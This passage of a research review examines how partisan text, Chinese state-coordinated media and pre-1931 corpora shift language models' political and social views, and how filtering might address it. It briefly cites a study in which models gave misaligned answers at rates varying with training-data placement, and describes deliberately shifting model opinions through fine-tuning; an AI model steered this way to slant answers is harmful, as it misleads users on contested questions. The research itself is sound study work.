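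Feng and colleagues proposed combining models with different political leans. They preferred this to filtering out political text, which they thought risked censorship and excluding people from political participation. The combination scored 90.9% on misinformation detection, compared with 88.6% for the best single partisan model. It also beat the best single model on both hate speech data sets by one to two points. But combining models usually improves accuracy whatever their politics, because their random errors partly cancel out. The published results compare the combination only with single models, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from political variety. A fairer test would compare the partisan group with an equal number of ordinary RoBERTa models.

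### Larger models and other kinds of text

Later researchers mostly used fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller set of examples, often questions with answers. In *PoliTune*, Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024) fine-tuned Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, two open models many times the size of RoBERTa. They collected right-leaning posts from Truth Social, Trump's social network, and left-leaning posts from Reddit. A larger model selected posts and wrote an instruction that each could answer, producing 9,000 right-leaning and 11,000 left-leaning examples. The team also used these to build smaller sets of paired answers. Both models moved in the intended direction on the political compass.

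Training on posts without instructions moved the model much less, probably because raw posts teach a model how the people who posted them write, whereas questions with answers teach it to write that way when asked for its opinion. *PoliTune* is therefore better evidence about post-training than about political documents in a pretraining corpus.

Its evidence on economic views is also thin. The team had GPT-4 score answers to five prompts about parties, politicians and ideology. Two of the prompts were identical, and none asked about economic policy. The compass does cover economics, but some of the published answers reflect a party's style more clearly than its positions. One fine-tuned Llama, apparently a left-leaning version, strongly agreed that controlling inflation matters more than controlling unemployment, a view more often associated with the right. It justified this by appealing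 to stagnant wages and "a more equitable economy for everyone".

Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, tested whether a political lean taught in one language appears in others. They turned 5,000 left-leaning and 5,000 right-leaning statements from English-language party manifestos into training examples in which the preferred answer was to agree or disagree, depending on the lean they wanted. They trained left-leaning and right-leaning versions of two small models, Llama3.1-8B and Microsoft's Phi-3.5, then gave each version the 239 voting-advice statements in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian.

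The models' answers shifted in all five languages, with few significant differences between languages. The shift to the right was much larger than the shift to the left because the models had started out on the left. The training examples used the same question templates as the test, which probably made the effect look larger than it would be in ordinary use. When the team asked for opinionated summaries instead, almost all the models still leaned left, including those trained to lean right, though these did so less strongly. The shift across languages still matters for filtering because it suggests that English documents can influence answers in German or Italian. Weeber and colleagues did not test non-Western languages or training in a language other than English.

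Text can also convey social attitudes without arguing for them. Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*, collected 593 bestselling novels published from 1950 to 2019. They fine-tuned Llama 3 70B, Mixtral and Gemini separately on each decade's novels and had every version complete each test sentence 50 times. In one sentence, a job applicant described the chief executive of the company interviewing them. The Llama trained on 1950s novels made the executive a woman in 4 completions (8%), and the one trained on 2010s novels did so in 11 (22%), a difference that could plausibly be due to chance. For a sentence about someone defacing a monument, the share of completions that associated the act with Islam rose more, from 22% to 48%.

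Some of the answers probably reflect the original model more than the novels. The Llama trained on 1950s novels made a mathematician Black in 28% of completions and white in 20%, a pattern it is unlikely to have learned from bestsellers of that decade. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* warns that a model first trained on modern text may keep modern assumptions even after tuning on older works. The novels study also measures how models portray people, so it is only indirect evidence about their views on policy.

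Apart from an experiment that continued pretraining on scripted Chinese news, the closest recent successor to Feng and colleagues' design is *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on articles from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI generates with its Grok model. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) cites research showing that Grokipedia largely derives from Wikipedia but has much longer articles, and that it differs most on political and controversial subjects. Unlike Feng and colleagues, Elbouanani and colleagues used the same 52,304 article subjects from both sources, so a difference in topics cannot explain the results.

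The researchers then put the models into five-turn debates with simulated users of different political orientations and measured how often a model accepted a user's argument. After training on Wikipedia, Qwen3-8B was 13.1 percentage points more likely to accept an argument from a left-leaning user than from a right-leaning one. After training on Grokipedia, it was 1.2 points more likely to accept one from a right-leaning user. For Qwen3-32B, the gap was 8.6 points after training on Wikipedia and 0.1 after training on Grokipedia.

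These shifts are large for models that had already completed pretraining and post-training. They are shifts in whose arguments a model accepts, which is related to but distinct from its own stances. Another language model wrote Grokipedia, so the text's style and length may account for part of the effect.

### Training from scratch

All these experiments start with a model that has already learned from a great deal of political writing. A cleaner test would train one model from scratch on a left-leaning corpus and another on a right-leaning one. Nobody appears to have published that experiment with a full language model.

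*Persona Perspectives* (2026) comes closest to such an experiment. It trained liberal and conservative models on about 69 million tokens each, including partisan news and political podcasts, and matched the amount of news from each side year by year. But these are word2vec models, an older kind that represents each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. They can show that liberals and conservatives use a word in different contexts, but they cannot answer a question about tax. Each side's corpus was also about 1/85,000 the size of Olmo 3's.

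### Whether text added last counts for more

Without such an experiment, it is hard to dismiss the objection that continued pretraining and fine-tuning may exaggerate the effect of political text in an ordinary corpus. In these experiments, the partisan text comes last and often makes up all the new material, and either its timing or its concentration could inflate its effect. In an ordinary corpus, the same documents would be scattered among trillions of other tokens, with post-training still to come.

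The timing of training data does affect a model. *Fresh in memory* (2025) reports that researchers can tell from a model's internal activity how recently it trained on something, and that further training on mixed data does not erase this trace. A trace need not affect the model's answers, but *A helps B while B hurts A* (2026) shows that order can. The researchers trained models on two sets of examples in both orders, keeping everything else the same. For one pair of sets, the order changed the result by 9.55 percentage points under the usual schedule, in which the adjustments to the model shrink as training goes on. When the adjustments stayed the same size, the difference grew to 15.12 points. For the one pair tested under both schedules, shrinking the adjustments therefore reduced the advantage of coming last but did not remove it.

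The most direct evidence comes from *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which studied documents about the behaviour of AI systems rather than politics. It placed the same mix of about 500 million tokens throughout training, in the last 9%, or in the last 1%. Late placement had a larger effect on base models. After post-training, however, documents about well-behaved AI worked slightly better when spread throughout training. Models trained that way gave misaligned answers 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for those that received the documents in the last 1%. If political text has similar effects, the objection applies more to Feng and colleagues' models, which had no post-training, than to finished assistants.

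Researchers who add documents late in training disagree about whether this overstates or understates the text's effect. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), which added text about compassion to a Llama model, allows that the late text may have had extra influence, or that the same text might have done more if mixed in from the start. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) gives a reason to expect the second, because early training can limit how well a model fits later data, especially if the model is small. This could help explain why most of the shifts in RoBERTa and GPT-2 were modest. By the same reasoning, the bigger Qwen model should have shifted more, but Elbouanani and colleagues found that it shifted less.

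Concentration seems to matter at least as much. Besides their balanced set, Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 200 left-leaning or right-leaning answers about economics, which also shifted its views on unrelated topics. They then repeated the training with an equal amount of ordinary assistant data mixed in. The left-leaning version kept about half of its shift and remained significantly changed in all ten topic areas tested, while the right-leaning version remained so in only two. The number of partisan examples was the same, and they still came at the end of training, so dilution alone removed much of the effect. Political text is far more dilute in a pretraining corpus, where only about one document in twenty leans left or right, than in this mixed training data.

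Later training may weaken the effect further. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes conflicting results for documents added between pretraining and post-training. The documents' influence persisted through reinforcement learning in one study but mostly disappeared in another when the model was trained to reason.

The objection therefore weakens these experiments as measures of how much political text changes a model's lean, but not as evidence that it can. RoBERTa's six-point shift after training on left-leaning Reddit text does not predict what would happen if a developer deleted the same posts before pretraining. The model would still learn from the other left-leaning writing in its corpus, and no final round of training would push it to the right.

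## Chinese state media in training data: six linked studies

Experiments that add political text to training data show what a model can learn from it, but not whether commercial models have learned the same things from the web. Waight, Yang and colleagues examined both questions in *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, May 2026), which reports six studies of government-controlled text, five of them about China. The team looked for the text in an open corpus, tested whether commercial models had memorised it, trained a model on it, and then checked commercial models' answers for the same effect.

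The researchers chose China partly because its government controls the press through a traceable mechanism. The Communist Party's Publicity Department and other central bodies direct newspapers to print prepared scripts. Some of the team had already identified 530,694 such articles published in party and commercial newspapers between 2012 and 2022. The full team added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping. They call both sets "state-coordinated media" and avoid the word "propaganda" because people often use it to attack media they oppose.

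### Study 1: copied text in an open corpus

The team compared these articles with the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus drawn from Common Crawl, which has about 189 million documents in Chinese. They broke each document into overlapping five-word sequences and measured how many of them two documents had in common. If no sequence repeats within a document, the measure is:

Similarity = shared sequences / √(sequences in A × sequences in B)

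A score of 0.2 or more counted as a match. To match a 600-word article, a web page of the same length must share about 120 of the article's sequences, and a page four times as long must share about 240. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs. Among pairs scoring between 0.2 and 0.3, one judged that 86% involved copying, and the other 95%.

About 3.1 million Chinese documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. Documents that mentioned football or the weather matched at about this rate. Among those that mentioned political leaders or institutions, between 3.3% and 24% matched, depending on the keyword. When Waight and colleagues searched the corpus in the same way for text copied from Wikipedia, 0.13% of documents matched, a ratio of about 12 to one. They also point out that the 3.1 million matches outnumber documents from the Chinese Wikipedia site by 41 to one, but this exaggerates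 the difference because it compares copied text from anywhere in the corpus with pages from a single site.

Most of the matching documents share some passages with a state article rather than reprinting it, and many are web pages that combine several unrelated items. Only 12.2% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, compared with 7.6% of all Chinese documents. The ten sites with the most matches included those of the state news agency Xinhua, a biotech company and a machine manufacturer, as well as a site for reading fiction. The team thinks that some matches come from newspapers that had to print the scripts, but that more come from official phrasing that has spread across the Chinese internet.

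A match shows that a page shares wording with a state text, whether or not the page agrees with it, so a critic who quotes a party communiqué at length would count just as a loyal newspaper would. The two collections also cover only part of what the state writes. When the team compared a sample of the corpus with 7.2 million Xinhua articles and almost ten years of television news transcripts, a larger share of it matched.

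### Study 2: phrases that commercial models have memorised

OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose how much Chinese state text is in their training data, so the team looked for signs that the companies' models had memorised it. They picked the 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguish state-coordinated media from other Chinese web text, and about as many that are typical of the other text. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase, and counted the phrase as memorised if less than 40% of the characters in the model's ending had to be changed to match the real one.

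GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and two versions of Claude 3 completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases. These rates were at least as high as those for the ordinary web phrases.

One phrase that a model completed perfectly ends, in translation, "strengthen the Four Confidences, and achieve the Two Upholds". Slogans like this are so formulaic that a model might be able to guess them. The team therefore estimated how predictable each set of phrases was, and found the state phrases harder to predict than the ordinary ones. (Some of the ordinary phrases are themselves formulaic, such as the disclaimer that a website puts on reposted articles.)

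A model's ability to complete an official slogan is good evidence that the wording was in its training data, but it doesn't show where the wording came from. Company websites also repeat official phrases, so a model could memorise them without training on any state newspapers. Completing a slogan also doesn't show that the slogan has affected the model's answers to other questions.

### Study 3: further training on scripted news

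To measure the effect on answers, the team continued pretraining copies of Llama 2 13B, a Meta model whose original training data contained very little Chinese. They trained one copy on scripted news and another on unscripted articles from state-controlled Chinese newspapers, matched to the scripted articles by broad topic, year and length. They trained a third on ordinary Chinese web pages from CulturaX, after removing pages that overlapped with state-coordinated text. All the copies then went through the same short post-training, mostly in English.

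The team asked each copy 144 questions about China in Chinese, and GPT-4o compared its answers with those of a Llama that had received only the post-training. A copy trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Those articles contain at most 3.3 million tokens, at 512 or fewer each, which is a tiny amount for pretraining. Unscripted news and ordinary web pages also made the answers more favourable, but less so.

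The published answers to "Is China an autocracy?" come from copies trained on 64,000 documents. The model without the extra Chinese text answered that China is autocratic and that its central government holds power. The copy trained on scripted news answered that China is a democratic country whose system "fully reflects people's democracy". The copy trained on unscripted news also denied that China is an autocracy, but described its system as a hybrid. The copy trained on web pages still called China autocratic.

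Another published example fits the overall result less well. When the team asked whether Chinese local elections are fair, the copy trained on ordinary web pages called them fair and described a multi-party system, while the copy trained on unscripted state news mentioned "many unfair regulations". The 80% figure also measures only how often answers became more favourable, not by how much. To check the size of the change, the team had GPT-4o rate each answer separately, and scripted news again had the largest effect.

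The effect was strongest in simplified Chinese, the script of the training articles. It carried over most to traditional Chinese and Japanese and somewhat less to Korean, following the number of tokens each shares with simplified Chinese. English answers also shifted, but less. Weeber and colleagues found a roughly equal shift across five European languages, perhaps because those languages share an alphabet and much of their vocabulary. If so, filtering the training data in one language would reduce the effect more in closely related languages than in distant ones.

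As in other experiments of this kind, the added text came last in training, which may inflate its effect. But that applies to all three copies, so it cannot explain why scripted news had the largest effect. Subject matter might explain part of the difference. The team matched articles on broad categories such as local politics, so the scripted articles could still have dealt more often with leaders and party meetings.

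The team repeated the experiment with the newer Llama 3.1 8B and reached the same conclusions. They also translated the post-training examples into Chinese, which made the effect smaller. Even politically neutral post-training can apparently weaken what a model has learned from state text if both are in the same language.

### Studies 4 and 5: the same question in Chinese and English

If commercial models have learned from this text, they should describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. The formula for a mixture of writers leads to the same prediction, because a question in Chinese gives more weight to people who write in Chinese, and on some political subjects almost a quarter of their documents overlap with state text.

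The team first tested this on GPT-3.5 in November 2023. In both languages, they asked it questions such as whether a leader is a dictator or a parliament is a "rubber stamp". They then translated the answers into one language so that readers could not tell which had been written in Chinese. Nine research assistants fluent in Chinese chose the answer more favourable to the leader, institution or country. For questions about China, they chose the one originally written in Chinese 75.3% of the time. For questions about other countries, the figure was 52.8%, about what guessing would produce.

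The team then used language models as judges to test more systems with a larger set of questions. This table shows how often the answer to the Chinese version was more favourable to China:

| Model | Chinese version more favourable |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88.2% |

For both companies, the more capable model in the pair had the larger gap. Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for the United States or the United Kingdom, so answers in Chinese are not simply more favourable to every government.

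Few people ask chatbots questions such as whether a parliament is a rubber stamp, so the team repeated the test with questions from real users. They used 822 Chinese prompts from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All the questions mentioned Xi or the Communist Party. Every model was again more favourable in Chinese.

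The team estimated that only about 1.7% of the Chinese conversations in WildChat opened with Chinese politics. Nearly half of these asked ChatGPT to write something, such as a school essay, and about 30% asked for information or an opinion. The slant may therefore reach readers mostly through text that someone else asked a model to write.

### Study 6: press freedom in 37 countries

The last study tested whether the pattern extends beyond China. The team chose 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its national language, so that its own media would dominate the training data in that language. They asked two GPT and two Claude models 4,941 questions about these countries' institutions and leaders, in English and in the national language.

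The less free a country's press, as measured by the campaign group Reporters Without Borders' index, the more favourable the answers in its own language were to its government, compared with answers in English. In countries with the freest press, such as Norway and Estonia, answers in the national language were about as favourable as those in English, or slightly less so.

In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) counted web pages from state and public media in FineWeb-2, an open corpus of text in languages other than English. Among smaller languages, these outlets supplied 8.3% of the pages in Turkmen, mostly from outlets that the state controls, and 7.7% in Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, all from outlets with editorial independence. The Norwegian case suggests that control over content matters, not simply how much a state-funded outlet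 publishes.

The relationship across countries is only a correlation, and ten of the 37 fall into the index's two lowest categories. Countries with little press freedom differ from freer countries such as Norway in many other ways, including how much text in their languages is online. A model that writes poorly in Turkmen might give bland answers, which a judge could mistake for favourable ones.

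The team's best reply to this is that they also asked about the United States and China in the same 37 languages. If the models were simply blander or more polite in some languages, the pattern should have appeared in those answers too. It generally did not, though answers in the languages of less free countries did favour China somewhat. The main result also held when the team compared against Spanish instead of English, and when they used other measures of media freedom. It was much weaker for questions about named leaders, especially with Claude, which tends to avoid judging politicians.

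The team also looked for the same effect in a nonpolitical subject, the ages at which 59 countries vaccinate children. Models usually gave the American schedule. When a country's schedule differed from the American one, GPT-4o gave the national answer about 8% of the time if 60% of the language's speakers lived in that country, and about 17% of the time if 98% did. A health ministry can apparently influence answers in its language much as a propaganda department can, by publishing most of what exists on a subject.

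### Other explanations and newer models

Waight and colleagues accept that each study has other possible explanations, but argue that media control best explains all six together. The main alternative explanation is that Chinese speakers write more favourably about China than English speakers do, with or without state scripts. Study 3 supports both explanations. Scripted news had the largest effect, but web pages without any detectable state text also made answers more favourable. Even those pages come largely from a censored internet, so they do not show what Chinese speakers would write freely.

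Post-training may also contribute. If developers do most of it in English, it will correct a slant less thoroughly in Chinese. The effect of translated post-training examples in study 3 fits this explanation. Nobody outside the companies can separate these causes, because doing so would require a commercial model trained without the state text.

The age of the models was an easier problem to fix. The paper spent almost a year and a half in review, and the team describes the models it tested as "essentially retired" in an article for the political science site Good Authority, *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*. They reran the tests on newer models, and GPT-5.5, which has since been succeeded, showed the same relationship between press freedom and favourable answers.

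*Memorization Evidence*, part of the project's website, reports that newer and larger models complete more of the state phrases. Some of the increase may come from changes in the test, because the new models were told to continue the text without comment and could write up to four times as much. These changes do not affect the comparison between state phrases and ordinary ones within each model.

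The rerun also showed that comparing a model's answers in two languages misses any slant they share. In *Model Audit*, another page on the website, V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives the answer more favourable to China in Chinese only 59% of the time. That is close to no difference, but its English answers are already strongly pro-China.

*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested answers about Taiwan's sovereignty and found that a DeepSeek model was 40 percentage points more biased in English than in Chinese. Given the mix of languages in its training data, one would expect more bias in Chinese. The researchers suggest that DeepSeek may have deliberately tuned the English answers, but call this speculative. DeepSeek has to follow Chinese rules on AI, so its models are a poor test of what state text in training data does by itself.

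The six studies examine indirect influence, in which a government writes for its own citizens and the text ends up in the training data of models built by others. Waight and colleagues have no evidence that any government has set out to influence American models this way, though they expect some to try.

### What blocking official sites would miss

A developer who wanted to remove Chinese state media would probably start with a blocklist of official websites. The figures from study 1 show how little this would achieve. Known government and news sites supply 7.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, or about 14.5 million. They hold only 12.2% of the 3.1 million matches, or about 380,000. (This assumes that documents without a usable web address resemble the rest.) As a filter for copied state text, the list would have these scores:

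Precision = 0.38 million / 14.5 million ≈ 2.6%

Recall = 0.38 million / 3.1 million ≈ 12%

The developer would lose 14.5 million documents, including most of the corpus's Chinese journalism, and keep almost nine tenths of the copied text. The list of sites was incomplete, so the true recall is probably somewhat higher. But adding a few large sites would not help much, since the ten sites with the most matches hold only about 21,000 matches. A list limited to government sites would delete less and catch fewer matches.

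Counting by website also understates how much state text a corpus contains. Li and colleagues used that method and found that state media make up only 0.2% of the Chinese pages in FineWeb-2, about an eighth of the share that Waight and colleagues found by matching text. The comparison is rough because the corpora and the lists of outlets differ, but it suggests that an audit based on web addresses could miss much of the state text in a corpus.

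Matching the text itself would catch far more, if the developer already had a collection of state articles to match against, but it would miss paraphrases and short quotations. It would also remove up to 24% of the documents on some political subjects, including foreign news reports and critical essays that quote official statements at length. Deleting only the copied passages would keep more of this writing, but an essay criticizing a communiqué makes little sense without the passages it quotes.

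Chinese critics of the party have published less than they would have without censorship, and neither filter could restore that missing work, even by removing every state article. In study 3, the team had already removed state-coordinated text from the web pages, but training on them still made Llama more favourable to the government.

Many assistants also search the web while answering, which exposes them to state media again after training. Li and colleagues gave models articles from different countries' state media and asked them about territorial disputes. The answers shifted towards the claims of the country the articles came from, most strongly when the articles were in English and aimed at foreign readers.

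## Models trained only on early twentieth-century and older text

Blocklists and text matching remove documents one at a time and leave most of the related writing in place. Several teams have excluded far more by training models from scratch only on text written up to a chosen date. Most of these teams want to study history rather than the politics of AI, but their models also provide a contrast that was missing from the comparisons of modern corpora.

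The largest of these models is Talkie. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) trained it on English books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions from before 1931, which are out of copyright in the United States. They also trained a "modern twin", using the same design and amount of computation, on FineWeb, a corpus of recent web pages.

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents TypewriterLM. Almost 98% of its training text comes from books in Harvard's library, and the rest includes parliamentary debates and court proceedings. Ranke-4B, from a team of economists in Zurich and Cologne, is a family of models with five cutoff dates, according to a summary on the software news site daily.dev. Kocur, an independent researcher working alone, trained three small Polish models, mostly on newspapers and magazines,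 for about $104 in computing costs (*Wieszcz-XIX*, 2026). *Lüshi-1840* (2026) applies the idea to Classical Chinese and lists several other models of this kind.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens in corpus | Latest text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion | 1930 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion | 1913 |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion | 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 or 1946 |
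| Wieszcz-XIX | 47, 107 or 349 million | 6.7 billion | 1918 |

### Women, race, punishment and empire

*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) contains the broadest record of Talkie's views. The researchers turned 12 questions from old opinion surveys into unfinished sentences, such as one about a married woman who takes a paid job when her husband can support the household. Talkie and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each completed the sentences with a verdict and a reason. The researchers drew 25 answers per sentence and, among the coherent ones, gave priority to the most common verdict.

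The two models gave opposing answers on 10 of the 12 subjects. Talkie called the death penalty for murder "justifiable" and marriage between a man and a woman of different races "unsuccessful, because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage". The other subjects included contraception, abortion, same-sex relations and women in high political office. People who chatted with Talkie also noticed that it endorsed equality in the abstract but judged particular groups differently.

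Ten out of 12 overstates how often the models would disagree in general, because the team looked for contested moral questions and drew four of them from a list ranked by how far public opinion had moved since the 1970s. GPT-5.5 avoided taking a side in 94 of 300 trial answers, so the team made it choose one. Talkie's answers were divided on spanking children and on euthanasia. GPT-5.5 is also a much more capable model with different post-training, so the corpus is only one of several possible explanations for the disagreement. Yakura and colleagues note that Talkie's twin would make a closer comparison, but they did not test it.

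The evidence on empire and foreign affairs is anecdotal. In a conversation that one user posted online, Talkie answered that George V ruled India and that India would certainly never be free. A comment in the forum thread *On what data is it trained?* quotes the Ranke-4B project page, which reports that the 1913 version named tensions in the Balkans or Austro-German ambitions as the gravest dangers to peace. Single answers like these show that a model can produce a view, but not that it would do so consistently.

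Writers of the period disagreed about empire too. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well models represent the years 1831 to 1930, includes a question about who brought Western education to India. A colonial commission credited the British official Thomas Macaulay in 1882, while a nationalist Indian historian writing in 1922 credited Indians themselves. Both passages are older than Talkie's cutoff, so the view the model expresses may depend on the prompt, as it does for a modern model.

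### Antisemitism in the Polish models

Kocur prompted two of the Polish models with the phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", after a province of Austria-Hungary, and both continued it as a newspaper column. The middle-sized model described a Jewish tavern-keeper as promoting drunkenness and unfit for public office, a stock figure in anti-Jewish writing of the time. The largest wrote in the style of a demographic report and made up the numbers. It said there were about 700,000 foreign Jews in Galicia, and a few lines later that there were 82,000 Jews there in total.

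Since that prompt names the subject, Kocur also tested the largest model with openings from documents that mention no national, ethnic or religious group. Of 2,577 continuations, 320 (12.4%) mentioned one. Kocur read 32 of these and judged 3 to be prejudiced. If those 32 are typical, about 1.2% of all the continuations contain prejudice, but the sample is so small that the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 3%. Five modern language models applied the same written criterion to 301 of the continuations, and the share they judged prejudiced ranged from 6.3% to 39.9%. A developer filtering old newspapers with one of these models would get a very different corpus depending on which model they used.

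Kocur chose to leave the prejudice in the models. The antisemitic text is evidence that the models have learned how people wrote at the time, and suppressing it would make them less useful to historians. Because Kocur also treats the text as a hazard, the models come with a warning and terms of use, and Kocur advises against putting them in a public chatbot without a filter and a clear explanation of what they are.

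### Socialism, trade unions and markets

No published test appears to cover these models' views on socialism, trade unions or markets. The closest of Yakura and colleagues' 12 items is about married women's jobs. They tried sentences about public relief for the poor, but when a sentence began with the amount the government spends, Talkie completed it with a word like "large" instead of a judgement. *Chronologic* has a question on what a liberal British politician of the early 1840s might have written about the "necessaries of life", but it tests whether a model can write as a particular kind of person, so it doesn't show which side the model takes by default.

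The results on marriage and race don't reliably predict what such a test would find, because most of the classic ideological literature predates the cutoff. The *Communist Manifesto* appeared in 1848, and the campaign for an eight-hour day, the founding of Europe's labour parties and the Russian Revolution all came before 1931. Talkie's views on strikes could be to the left or right of a modern model's.

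Researchers could give Talkie and its twin the same statements about public ownership or the right to strike, as long as the wording would have made sense in 1930. The 1929 and 1933 versions of Ranke-4B might allow a finer comparison. They should share most of their training text, so a difference between their economic views would come largely from text written in the first years of the Depression.

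### What changes along with the date

The best evidence that the training text itself makes a difference comes from comparing Talkie with its twin, a model of the same design trained on modern text with the same amount of computation. Underwood and colleagues measured which of several passages each model gave the highest probability, where one was authentic and the others were wrong or out of period. On questions that required filling a gap in a text, Talkie gave the authentic passage the highest probability 39.5% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the twin. Because the models are otherwise matched, the difference must come from the training text. Some of it reflects prose style rather than opinion, since modern models tend to assign higher probability to modern phrasing.

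Together with the answers on race and punishment, this supports the view that a model's default opinions follow its corpus when the whole corpus changes, but it doesn't show which part of the change is responsible. Talkie's corpus has no blogs or forums, and at 260 billion tokens it is less than a twentieth the size of Olmo 3's. It also contains many scanning errors. In the Polish corpus, 9 of 20 sampled passages were so scrambled that Kocur could not reconstruct them, sometimes because the software had interleaved columns.

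Talkie's answers can reflect a period well before its training cutoff. The historian Benjamin Breen tested the model before its release and reported the results in Breen (2026), *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* When he asked 100 copies what year it was, the median answer was around 1860. One copy answered that James Buchanan was president and that Abraham Lincoln was expected to succeed him. Breen thinks that post-training on etiquette manuals shifted the chat version towards late Victorian polite society, although the base model contains detailed knowledge of the 1920s. If so, the views Talkie expresses in conversation may be closer to those of a particular sort of Victorian author than to those of 1930.

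Writers whose work survives are not a cross-section of the population. When Breen asked 70 copies of Talkie about themselves, the answers overwhelmingly described men, often living in London, with occupations such as physician, journalist and gentleman. Libraries' choices about what to collect narrow the sample further. One university library in Kraków supplied almost four fifths of the Polish corpus, so if it collected few union newspapers, the models learned from few. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, who work on Ranke-4B, relay a fellow researcher's warning that models like theirs can reproduce colonial hierarchies, because texts survive and are digitised unequally and some languages dominate.

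People can easily mistake such a model's views for those of a whole population. Yakura and colleagues had 240 people in the United States and Britain chat with either Talkie or GPT-5.5 and predict its verdicts. Before and after the chat, participants rated how much people about 100 years ago valued being kind, honest and good, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 in the Talkie group and from 5.54 to 5.39 in the GPT-5.5 group. Yet Talkie's verdicts had matched majority opinion in the oldest available polls on only five of the eight items that could be checked. Those polls date from 1936 or later, so some of the mismatch may reflect real changes in opinion. Many participants had also asked Talkie about race and sex, the topics on which the past looks worst today, before giving their second ratings.

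Models trained on modern text can also imitate the past on request. When Underwood and colleagues had models write short passages or dialogue for a given historical setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 71.4 and the post-trained Talkie 32.9, on a scale where authentic passages average about 90. The modern models still tended to caricature, with too many "thees" and "thous" and overly pious women. The experiment with archaic bird names showed that narrow training can also bring out nineteenth-century answers in a modern model. The cutoff most clearly changes the views a model expresses when it isn't asked to play a part.

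### Later knowledge in old corpora

Later knowledge gets into these models even though their training text is selected by date, which seems easier to identify than ideology. An earlier version of Talkie, with 7 billion parameters, could name the president in 1936 and list his New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues had filtered the corpus with a classifier that looks for anachronistic phrases. They explain that some modern documents carry the wrong date and some old books have modern introductions or footnotes.

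Luo and colleagues found one way that later text entered their corpus. A library may date a volume of a journal or other series by the year the series began, so a volume from the 1960s can appear to predate 1913. They traced two of TypewriterLM's answers, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to such volumes.

To measure how much later information had leaked into the models, researchers collected 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 and calculated the probability each model assigned to a description of each event. The historical models assigned lower probabilities to later events than to earlier ones, with the decline starting near the cutoff. For a modern Llama model, the probabilities stayed roughly flat. The researchers then asked the models about 1,744 of the events. The post-trained Talkie's answers showed knowledge of 53.3% of the events before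 its cutoff and 0.9% of those after it. For one post-trained version of TypewriterLM, the figures were 20.3% and 0.6%. The post-cutoff figures probably understate the leakage, because a model that recalls only a fifth of the events before its cutoff will also fail to recall much of what has leaked.

Before training, Kocur searched the Polish documents for anachronisms and removed 3,733 documents, about 2.5% of the text, including a small number of duplicates. Later checks showed that between 0.04% and 0.38% of the remaining text was written after 1918. Choosing the search terms was hard because some words that seem anachronistic appear in genuine text from the period. Kocur left out "Stalin", which was a surname in the press of 1914, and terms for Bolsheviks and soviets, which newspapers covered as current affairs in 1917 and 1918. Kocur also left out "Polish People's Republic", a phrase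 agitators used in 1905, decades before there was a communist state of that name. A political blocklist would run into the same difficulty.

The filter seems to have kept later facts out of the model. Kocur's largest model gave far lower probabilities to words for later things, such as "television", than to words from the period, while two modern Polish models did not. Given a sentence about when the Berlin Wall fell, it supplied the year 1896 and described a building collapse that killed a crown prince.

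Attitudes are harder to check. Luo and colleagues warn that TypewriterLM may have picked up social values from after 1913 and that their test would miss them. To find these values, someone would have to prompt the model for answers that might reveal them, then judge whether a person living in 1913 or earlier could have given those answers.

### Post-training with a modern judge

Ordinary post-training data would teach a historical model modern facts and manners. Levine and colleagues therefore took Talkie's first post-training examples from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then trained Talkie using Claude Sonnet 4.6's judgments of its answers, which raised its average score for following instructions from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they trained it on conversations between Talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this shapes the model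 in anachronistic ways, and the 7-billion-parameter version ended up "speaking in listicles".

Luo and colleagues were stricter, accepting an answer only if all its words came from a single historical passage, apart from a short list of common words such as "the" and "this". Modern models still helped write the questions and select the examples.

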